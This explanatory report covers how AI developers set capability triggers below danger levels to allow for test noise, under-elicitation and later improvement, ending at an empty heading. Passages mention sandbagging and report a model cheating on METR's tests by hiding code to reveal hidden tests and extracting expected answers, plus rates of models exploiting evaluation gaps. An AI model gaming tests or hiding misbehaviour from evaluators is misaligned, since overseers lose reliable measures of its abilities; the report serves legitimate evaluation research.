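# Safety margins in AI capability thresholds: allowing for measurement error and under-elicitation

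## What a safety margin is and why the trigger sits below the danger level

When AI models are tested for dangerous abilities, the safety margin is the distance between the test result at which a developer must act (the trigger) and the level of ability at which the model could enable severe harm. Developers set the trigger below the danger level because scores vary by chance, testers often fail to draw out everything a model can do, and people keep finding ways to improve a model after testing ends. A developer that waited for a test to show the full dangerous ability would often act too late.

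The practice grew out of the safety policies that AI companies began to publish in September 2023. In such a policy, a company names abilities that would call for stronger protection, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and commits to testing for them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025 and that nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds.

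A capability threshold is a level of ability, chosen in advance, at which a developer has to add safety measures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats it as a condition for continuing work on a model, which may go ahead if the model's abilities are below the threshold or if adequate measures are in place. Companies could in principle set limits on risk itself, such as an expected number of deaths, since harm is what they want to prevent. The paper argues for using ability instead because it is easier to evaluate than risk, which also depends on who uses the model and what defences they face.

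### From a feared harm to a test

A threshold starts as a concern about harm, and it takes several steps to turn that concern into something a test can measure. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. An official deciding whether to allow the deployment of an AI system worries that it would let software developers without security training attack critical infrastructure. The official narrows the worry to insiders, meaning developers who already work at the power station or the water company, and this changes which abilities matter. Insiders know the network, so help with scouting it adds little, but they lack the skill to move from machine to machine inside it while running malicious code. Gekker and colleagues suggest one possible threshold for the AI system's ability at this task, which is that standard security software would, with high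 probability, miss the intrusion.

The danger level, or capability of concern, is the level of ability at which a model could enable severe harm unless safeguards are in place.

Companies define their danger levels in words, and their definitions differ. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has a "High" level for a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". This wording may change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was on the way. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 describes a model that helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that OpenAI's definition concerns what a model can do and Google DeepMind's concerns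 the harm that follows, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. They also find that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification. Companies therefore have to use judgement to set the danger level before anyone runs a test.

Testers usually cannot test the dangerous act itself. They cannot ethically check whether an amateur with an AI model manages to build a bioweapon, but they can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*). The exam is a proxy task, a safe or cheap task whose result stands in for a dangerous ability that testers cannot measure directly.

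*Safety Cases* (2024) says that a developer who uses proxy tasks to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous must show two things. A model that fails the tasks must also be unable to carry out the harmful strategies, and it must keep failing the tasks as it learns or as people modify it during deployment.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies this to hacking. Its proxy tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. To decide which score matters, evaluators would first measure how a technical person with no security background does on the tasks with only an internet search, and how a cybersecurity apprentice does. A model is a concern if it raises the non-expert's performance to the apprentice's level.

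*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns, however, that results on proxy tasks do not always predict real decisions, especially where people and AI systems work together. It proposes that proxy tasks first be shown to predict results on similar tasks, and gives as an example a minimum out-of-sample R² of 0.25. This R² is the share of the variation in new results that a prediction accounts for, so a proxy task just above the minimum would still leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained.

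### The danger level and the trigger

The trigger is the test result that a developer has chosen as the point at which it must act. It is easy to confuse with the capability of concern, partly because writers use the word "threshold" for both. The capability of concern depends on what attackers lack, what defenders can stop and what a model could add, not on what anyone has measured. It can also shift even if the model stays the same. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, noted that a model which at first needs stricter protection might later need less if biological or cyber defences advance.

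Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* distinguishes "Red Line Capabilities", the abilities that would present too much risk under the company's current safeguards, from "Frontier Risk Evaluations", the tests for those abilities. The company also commits to acting as if a red-line ability is present when it cannot demonstrate that the ability is absent.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the higher of its two levels. This was a statement about the evidence, and whether Astra could in fact do what the Critical level describes was still an open question at the time.

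To illustrate the gap between the trigger and the danger level, suppose a developer scores a model by the percentage of proxy tasks it passes. Suppose also that good threat modelling and trials with human attackers have shown that the danger begins at 60% success with full elicitation, which means using the best prompts, tools and further training available to a serious attacker. No developer knows such a figure so exactly, but assuming it here keeps doubts about the proxy tasks separate from doubts about the score. Anthropic's 2023 policy similarly defined early signs of a model's ability to replicate itself by a 50% success rate over a listed set of tasks.

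If the trigger on this suite were set at 60%, a model that scored 57% would need no new safeguards. Whether that is the right decision depends on how far the model's real ability could exceed its measured score, both at the time of the test and in the months after it.

### Three errors between the score and the ability

One error is in the score itself. A suite has a limited number of tasks, and a different but equally fair selection would have given a somewhat different result. A model may also pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. These errors can raise or lower a score, and some causes specifically inflate it. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a task that was in the model's training data, so that the model can reproduce the solution from memory without doing the research that the task is meant to measure. Even without such inflation, a trigger at 60% is a poor one,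 because a model exactly at the danger level would score below 60% about half the time, and the developer would then clear it.

Another error comes from elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Testers can write better prompts, allow the model more computing time per answer, fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower set of examples) or improve its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act in steps. Doing too little of this leads to under-elicitation, a score below what the model can do. Shah and colleagues cite work on a cybersecurity benchmark in which tool use, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised performance by up to 20 times. On the 60% suite, a model that passes 45% of the tasks with plain prompts might pass 62% with good scaffolding, so a developer who tried only plain prompts would wrongly place it well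 below the danger level.

Safety training can also make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a model trained to be harmless may refuse a dangerous task it can do, and a refusal looks like a failure in the results. *Safety case template for frontier AI* separates ordinary under-elicitation, where the evaluators did not try hard enough, from sandbagging, where the model performs below its ability in the test. Testers can address ordinary under-elicitation by trying harder, but that may not overcome sandbagging.

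The remaining error comes from time. A test measures a model on one day, with the methods then available. After release, users build better scaffolding, developers add tools, and researchers publish new ways of prompting and fine-tuning, so a model accurately scored at 50% in spring may reach 60% by winter even though nobody has trained a new one. Before release, capabilities can change even faster because training continues between tests. Developers cannot test continuously because serious tests take a long time, as Anthropic explained in 2023. Models also come in discrete sizes, so a company that intends to stop below a danger level can pass it in a single step.

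### Why two of the errors push only one way

Noise can make a model's score too high or too low, and running more attempts and more tasks reduces it. Under-elicitation and later improvement behave differently. Apart from luck and leaked answers, a model cannot pass a task that is beyond its ability, but it can fail one well within its ability because of a clumsy prompt, a missing tool, a short time limit or a refusal. Weak testing therefore produces scores that are too low and rarely ones that are too high. Repeating the same weak test a hundred times would make the score more precise, but it would still be too low.

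Later improvement has the same bias because each new technique adds a way of using the model without removing the old ones, so the best result anyone can get from the model stays the same or rises. OpenAI's April 2025 framework therefore treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", on what may emerge in real use.

A model can nearly always do more than a test showed, but there are exceptions, because testers may use methods that an attacker does not have. Fine-tuning, for instance, normally requires the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a service that the developer offers, so a score obtained with it can overstate what an ordinary user could do. Shah and colleagues think a rule that testers should always put in more effort than the attacker would is probably too conservative. They leave the right amount of effort open, because there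 will always be some further way to improve a model's result. In 2023, Anthropic assumed that a thief might have the weights, and counted as part of a model's ability whatever the best-known techniques could add for less than 1% of the cost of training it.

The one-way bias also explains an objection to tests of this kind. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 text, accepts that tests give a lower bound on ability but objects that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". The objection is sound as far as it goes, because a developer who wants to treat a model as harmless needs to know what it cannot do, and a test shows only what it did. Anthropic had conceded in 2023 that nobody could truly set an upper bound on the abilities of a generative model. Developers usually deal with this by using a safety margin. They add to the test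 score an allowance for how much higher the real ability might be, then check whether the total is still below the danger level. The result is an estimated upper bound, which is only as reliable as the allowance.

On the 60% suite, the trigger therefore has to sit far enough below 60% that a model scoring just under it would still be below the danger level after allowing for all three errors. *Safety case template for frontier AI* also recommends sufficiently conservative thresholds, because evaluators can never see every improvement that others are making. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template policy, sets its benchmark scores low for the further reason that simple benchmarks only approximate the risky abilities. The 60% example assumes no such gap between the proxy tasks and the risky abilities, so a real developer would need some extra margin for it.

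A trigger can also be too low. Gekker and colleagues warn that an over-strict test leads to needless limits on useful models and may damage the test's credibility, making people slower to believe it when a real danger appears. Under Anthropic's first policy, if a model reached a trigger but closer analysis showed that it was nowhere near the danger level, the company would build new tests before it resumed training.

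Developers have other reasons to act early, mainly the time it takes to build safeguards. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have called the distance between the trigger and the danger level a "safety buffer", while the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses "safety margin". The distance may be measured in points on a test, months or effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If a company finds a training method that gets the same result from half the computation, a model trained by that method with the original amount of computation counts as having twice the effective compute. Because the measure puts bigger training runs and more efficient ones on a single scale, it is convenient for stating how much further a developer can train before the next test.

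A margin set in effective compute is hard to convert into a test score. A developer would need to know how steeply the score rises with scale just below 60% to work out how many points on the 60% suite correspond to, for example, a doubling of effective compute. In the published history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) records that in October 2024 it could not confidently predict a buffer of this kind with its techniques, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

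## Error in the test score itself

Much of the noise in a score comes from the choice of tasks, and a developer can calculate how large it is likely to be. The gap that this choice leaves between the score and the model's true success rate is the sampling error. On a test marked pass or fail, its typical size depends on the true success rate *p* and the number of tasks *n*:

standard error = √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

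For a model with a true rate of 60%, the standard error is 6.9 percentage points on 50 tasks and 3.5 points on 200. Scores are roughly normally distributed around the true rate, so about one in twenty falls more than 1.645 standard errors below it. A model exactly at the 60% danger level would therefore score below about 49% one time in twenty on a 50-task suite (60 − 1.645 × 6.9), and below about 54% equally often on a 200-task suite.

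Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, greater precision takes many more tasks. The developer would need about 260 tasks to bring that shortfall down to 5 points, and about 1,600 to bring it down to 2. For comparison, METR's suite of software tasks has about 230.

Running each task several times reduces the standard error less than spending the same number of attempts on new tasks. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Its results varied only on the rest. If each attempt at those remaining tasks has a 50% chance of success, eight attempts per task make the standard error about 16% smaller than one attempt does. One attempt at each of eight times as many tasks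 would make it 65% smaller.

### Tasks that resemble one another

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. But test writers build families of tasks on one idea, and a model that can exploit a certain database flaw will probably solve every task that depends on it. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the squared standard error by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tasks in a family and ρ measures how strongly results within a family are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always the same).

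If the 60% suite has 200 tasks in 40 families of five, and ρ is 0.5, the multiplier is 3, so the 200 tasks carry about as much information as 67 independent ones. The standard error rises from 3.5 to 6 points. A developer who ignored the families and set the trigger at 54% would clear a model at the danger level about one time in six.

METR's tasks fall into about 80 families of one to 20 tasks each. METR (2026) allows for this by redrawing its data at random many times, picking families first, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks. It recalculates the result for each redraw and uses the spread of those results as its confidence interval. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family.

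### Guard bands

Engineers who check products against legal limits have long had the same problem. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), the International Organization of Legal Metrology's edition of the international guide JCGM 106, gives the example of mercury in waste water. If an inspector accepts every sample that measures below the limit, there is a close to 50% chance that the true concentration in a sample reading just under the limit is above it.

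The remedy is to set an acceptance limit inside the legal limit. The gap between them, called the guard band, is commonly twice the standard uncertainty (the equivalent of a test score's standard error). A sample that measures at the acceptance limit then has a 2.3% chance of being over the legal limit, and the chance is smaller for lower readings.

For a capability test, the danger level takes the place of the legal limit and the trigger takes the place of the acceptance limit. The guard band is the part of the safety margin that covers noise. On the 60% suite, these are the triggers that would keep the chance of clearing a model at the danger level to 5% or to 2.3%:

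| Size of the suite | Standard error | Trigger for a 5% chance | Trigger for a 2.3% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 independent tasks | 6.9 points | 48.6% | 46.1% |
| 200 tasks in families of five (ρ = 0.5) | 6.0 points | 50.1% | 48.0% |
| 200 independent tasks | 3.5 points | 54.3% | 53.1% |
| 1,000 independent tasks | 1.5 points | 57.5% | 56.9% |

The band should go on the side of the limit that makes the worse mistake less likely. OIML also describes police radar with an uncertainty of 2%. On a road with a limit of 100 km/h, an officer who wants to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding needs a reading of about 107 km/h. The band lies above the limit there because it protects drivers from false accusations. For a developer testing for dangerous abilities, clearing a dangerous model is the worse mistake, so the band belongs below the danger level. A wider band makes that mistake less likely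 but increases the chance of restricting a harmless model.

### Counting the noise once

A developer can apply a guard band in two equivalent ways. With 200 independent tasks and a 5% chance of error, it can lower the trigger to 54.3% and compare the plain score with that. Or it can leave the limit at 60% and compare it with the upper confidence bound, which is the score plus about 5.7 points. Either way, a model that scores 52% passes and one that scores 56% fails.

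A developer who compares the upper bound with the lowered trigger counts the noise twice. A model then has to score below about 48.5% to pass. The chance of clearing a model at the danger level falls from one in twenty to about one in 2,000, but a model with a true rate of 50%, ten points below the danger level, would now set off the trigger about two times in three instead of one time in nine. Under the testing company Kiwa's rule for its laboratory work, the laboratory need not add a guard band where a standard test method already has one built into its limit.

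A developer that still wants odds of one in 2,000 can use a guard band of 3.3 standard errors and state that choice, so that nobody adds a second allowance without knowing about the first. Weak elicitation and later improvement need separate allowances because a confidence bound on the score covers neither.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

OIML's method assumes that whoever took the measurement has corrected for every significant systematic effect they know of. A systematic error shifts the result in the same direction each time, so a confidence interval does not show it.

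Some systematic errors come from broken tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems on which automatic tests decide whether a model's solution works. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research group Epoch AI (2026), which tracks AI progress, reports that OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is roughly one in six problems in the whole set.

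The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which pushes scores up. The two faults can't be relied on to cancel out, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Because the auditors looked at problems that models often failed, they were likely to find tests that were too strict. Their 59.4% figure is therefore weak evidence about the other 362 problems, where the fault would more likely be tests that accept wrong solutions.

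Task environments can also cause failures unrelated to ability. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, mention agents that could do a task but run into a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a fragile graphical interface. They also warn that test questions leak into training data, sometimes as close paraphrases, which are harder to find than exact copies.

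Leaks are hard to prevent in security testing. Gekker and colleagues describe a task in which the model has to find a flaw in a piece of code. Even if the developer keeps the flaw out of the training data, the model may look it up online, and the test then measures how well it uses known flaws. If the developer cuts off internet access, the test no longer resembles a real attack, since attackers normally have it.

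For a safety margin, the direction of the error matters more than its size. Leaked answers make a model look more dangerous than it is, which causes a false alarm. Faulty tests that reject correct work make it look less dangerous, so the developer may release it without the safeguards it needs.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measurements of time horizons show all of these errors at work on current models. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time that people typically need for the tasks which the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on each task, lets the model attempt it several times, and fits a curve:

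chance of success = σ( β (log *h* − log *t*) )

In this formula, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task as long as its horizon.

Time-horizon estimates for the most capable models have become very uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few failures from which to estimate an upper limit.

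METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The news site The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR now warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the analysis. In its March review, METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, and the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Better scores lowered the estimate because a few failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

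The human times are uncertain too. METR found that 80% of individual timings lay within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Where nobody had completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimated its length, and 80% of these estimates lay within a factor of four. METR probably overestimated the length of the longest tasks in the suite, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the leading models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

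METR also recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' results changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a handful of software optimisation tasks, which Opus 4.6 does well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR's explanation is that a few tasks can change a horizon a lot. If so, the drop was mostly sampling error, rather than the systematic error that leaked tasks would cause.

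*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need to complete it. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily elsewhere. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. A safety margin stated as a number of doublings in time horizon would represent a much smaller gain in capability in that flat stretch than above it.

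### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffolding (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

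The estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts. If they count as failures, which is METR's standard practice, the 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several informative long tasks then have no data. If they count as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

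Counting cheating as failure lowers a model's score, which makes it a lenient choice for a safety margin, though it may be a strict one for ranking models. A model may cheat because it cannot solve the task or because cheating is quicker, and in the second case the score understates its ability. To find out which, METR would have to close the loophole and run the task again.

Suppose a regulator had set the danger level at a 50-hour horizon and accepted any model whose upper confidence bound was below it. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would have failed, with upper bounds of 66 and 55 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had cheated most, would have passed, with an upper bound of 40 hours under the standard scoring.

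Cheating rates also vary widely between models, so no single correction would suit them all. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the startup Gray Swan tested how often models exploit gaps in an evaluation instead of doing the task, and found rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A low rate is reassuring only if the testers catch most of the cheating. METR wrote of Sol that seeing much less misbehaviour in future models could make it more worried, since those models might have learned to evade detection.

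### Tasks that stand in poorly for real harm

A score can be precise and obtained without cheating, yet still be a poor measure of the ability that worries the developer. METR's tasks, for example, are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check, and METR found that agents did worse on messier work.

Company data suggest that real work is much harder for AI models than benchmark tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. If these longer tasks were as hard for models as METR's, a model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's suite should succeed on well over half of them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models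 on real tasks from Epoch AI's work and found that none met the standard expected of an employee, including the two that led Epoch's index of capabilities.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because OpenAI's staff work with context that an agent may lack, and the company's agents were often different models from those METR tested. Still, some overstatement is plausible for research and software work. If he is right, a trigger based on METR's horizons would go off early for thresholds on automated AI research.

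It would be unsafe to assume the same for other dangers. An attacker who needs only one successful break-in can try many times, and can step in when the agent gets stuck. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can understate ability for a similar reason, because they measure average performance over many tasks, while the best performance under favourable conditions gives better early warning. The researchers tested an agent on one task, building a simple iPhone app and getting it into Apple's App Store, and it succeeded after one avoidable human intervention.

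### Which errors more tasks would cure

Adding tasks reduces sampling error, as long as they come from new families. It would also help at the top of METR's range, where there are too few tasks that the best models fail. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models, most of the new estimates lay within the earlier confidence intervals (METR, 2026), which is some evidence that those intervals were about the right width. In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its full title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

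Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, states that the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Longer tasks should help to establish an upper limit on a model's time horizon, but they are also the hardest to time, so METR may have to rely more on estimated lengths, which have larger errors.

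Adding tasks does not correct a fault that the new tasks share with the old ones, and it can make the consequences worse. Suppose that one task in six on the 60% suite rejects correct work, as in SWE-bench Verified, and that these faults are spread evenly across the tasks. A model at the danger level would then score about 50% on average, whatever the size of the suite. With 50 tasks and the 5% trigger of 48.6%, the developer would clear the model about 42% of the time. With 200 tasks, the trigger rises to 54.3% and the developer would clear it 89% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, the developer would almost always clear it. The larger suite justifies a narrower guard band, which no longer happens to cover the fault. If the human trials that fixed the danger level used the same faulty tasks, part of the error would cancel, because the faults would have lowered the danger level too.

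To remove such faults, people have to read the tasks and the models' attempts at them. METR already does some of this, using software to flag suspicious runs that several reviewers then check by hand. Kapoor and colleagues recommend a kind of test that goes further, with a few long, realistic tasks and close study of what the agent did. Using so few tasks brings back the sampling error that a large suite was meant to remove. They acknowledge that the variation between runs can be larger than the difference between two models, so a single success can show that a model is able to do a task, but a single failure is very weak evidence that it cannot.

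## Ability that a test fails to draw out

Even sound tasks produce too low a score if the testers do not give the model a fair chance at them. The size of the shortfall depends on which users the developer is considering. A customer using the developer's own product gets good tools and settings without any effort. A determined misuser may add much more, such as hundreds of attempts, expert guidance, a way around the model's refusals or further training.

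On the 60% suite, one model might score 40% with a plain prompt, 50% with the finished product's settings and 65% when used by a well-funded criminal group. A developer who tested with the product's settings would clear this model even with the trigger at 54%, because that trigger allows only for noise.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual ways to draw out ability that a test would otherwise miss. Besides improving prompts, tools and scaffolding, testers can have several copies of the model criticise one another's work, or generate many answers and keep the best. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and finds that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a developer can't assume that last year's best prompt is still the best. Its researchers now follow a checklist that has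 them set a baseline, run a pilot study, look for gross failures, and report which techniques helped and which did not.

### Tools and settings

A recent case shows how large the gap to ordinary use can be. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, and a model scores well if it needs few moves compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, which is the scaffolding together with the rules for what the model sees at each step.

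The Standard harness treats every company's models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and replaces the record with a summary when it grows long, a step called compaction. The two headline scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap is wide at every setting:

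| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

OpenAI had found the cause in July, when it investigated why its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on the games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). OpenAI had an interest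 in a better score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding product Codex, so ordinary customers get them by default. The lower of the two harness scores at maximum effort therefore falls 36 points short of what ordinary customers get, before any attacker tries to get more out of the model. The better run also cost about a third less, at about $17,300 against $26,100.

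ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare companies' models under identical conditions. That is reasonable for a ranking, but a developer who tests for dangerous abilities needs to know what a model can do with the best harness anyone is likely to give it. The developer can't test with a poor harness and correct for it afterwards, because the size of the correction may differ between models. The better harness nearly tripled Sol's score and raised Astra's by a little over half, although the two comparisons used different sets of games.

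Comparisons between models go wrong in the same way. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% was widely shared alongside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW had published the comparison too. A developer would repeat the mistake if it set a trigger using results from one harness and then tested the next model with a weaker harness.

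OpenAI found the faulty settings because a low score puzzled it. A developer has less reason to look for a broken setting when a model scores low on a test of whether it can help to make a bioweapon, because that result is good news. Shah and colleagues cite a twentyfold gain on a cybersecurity benchmark, which came from outside testers who kept looking. Their scaffolding, Project Naptime, gave an existing model better tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) reports that the model then exploited 71% of the test's vulnerabilities with one attempt and all of them with several.

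### How much the model may spend

Testers usually cap the tokens a model may use on one task to keep costs down. Until recently, extra tokens did not help most models, which got stuck early. That changed for hacking tasks with models released from about November 2025, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an experiment with the security company Irregular. These models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

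*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines whether the same holds outside hacking. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, used compaction to keep long attempts going, and let a model submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Each model attempted each task ten times, and in five of those attempts it learned after each submission whether the answer was right. The table gives the average gain from raising the budget from the largest in common use to the one in the experiment.

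| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the experiment | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

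The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely from model to model, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so solving one more adds about eight points. Scores on the software benchmarks rose little, partly because testers already run them with large budgets. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving when they reached the cap.

McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed AISI's results on 71 hacking tasks. All ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens, so none of those scores was a ceiling. The test for "still improving" was lenient, requiring a gain of only one point for every tenfold increase in tokens. The scores are also lower bounds because the researchers used the same simple methods on every benchmark and did not try to build the best scaffolding for any of them.

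AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points to a model's success rate. It illustrated this with a model that goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If scores on the suite with the 60% danger level rose at this rate, a model that scored 40% with 2.5 million tokens would reach about 63% with 50 million, so a 20-point safety margin would have been too small.

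Small token budgets especially shorten time horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that when a task takes a person ten times as long, an agent needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, so a token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. For the leading models on its hacking tasks, AISI estimates an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier found that this horizon, measured with the smaller budget, doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, going from 2 to 14 hours would take about 13 months.

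The 14-hour figure is somewhat uncertain because it exceeds the longest task in the suite, which takes a person 12 hours. AISI also reports that two recent models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, succeeded almost every time on the suite's longest tasks with the small budget of 2.5 million tokens, so testers would need harder tasks to measure what a larger budget adds.

More tokens help most where a model can check its own work. A hacking program either breaks into the system or fails, and the model can try again. Medical advice gives no such signal, and every model's score on HealthBench levelled off within the usual budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the software told the model whether its answer was right, and 9 points when it did not. A small token budget is therefore likely to understate a model's hacking ability more than its biological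 knowledge, although a single medical benchmark is limited evidence for this.

Testers can afford large token budgets for many tests. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Tasks that take people weeks cost much more. Kapoor and colleagues mention an Anthropic experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler for about $20,000. Spending that much on each of hundreds of tasks would cost millions of dollars. They suggest that testers report success per dollar, so readers can tell what a given attacker could afford.

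Irregular proposes setting the budget where the cost per success is lowest. With a smaller budget, runs end too early to succeed, and with a larger one, most of the extra money goes on attempts that have already failed. This is a sensible estimate of what an economical criminal would spend, but an attacker with one valuable target would spend much more.

### What published evaluations leave out

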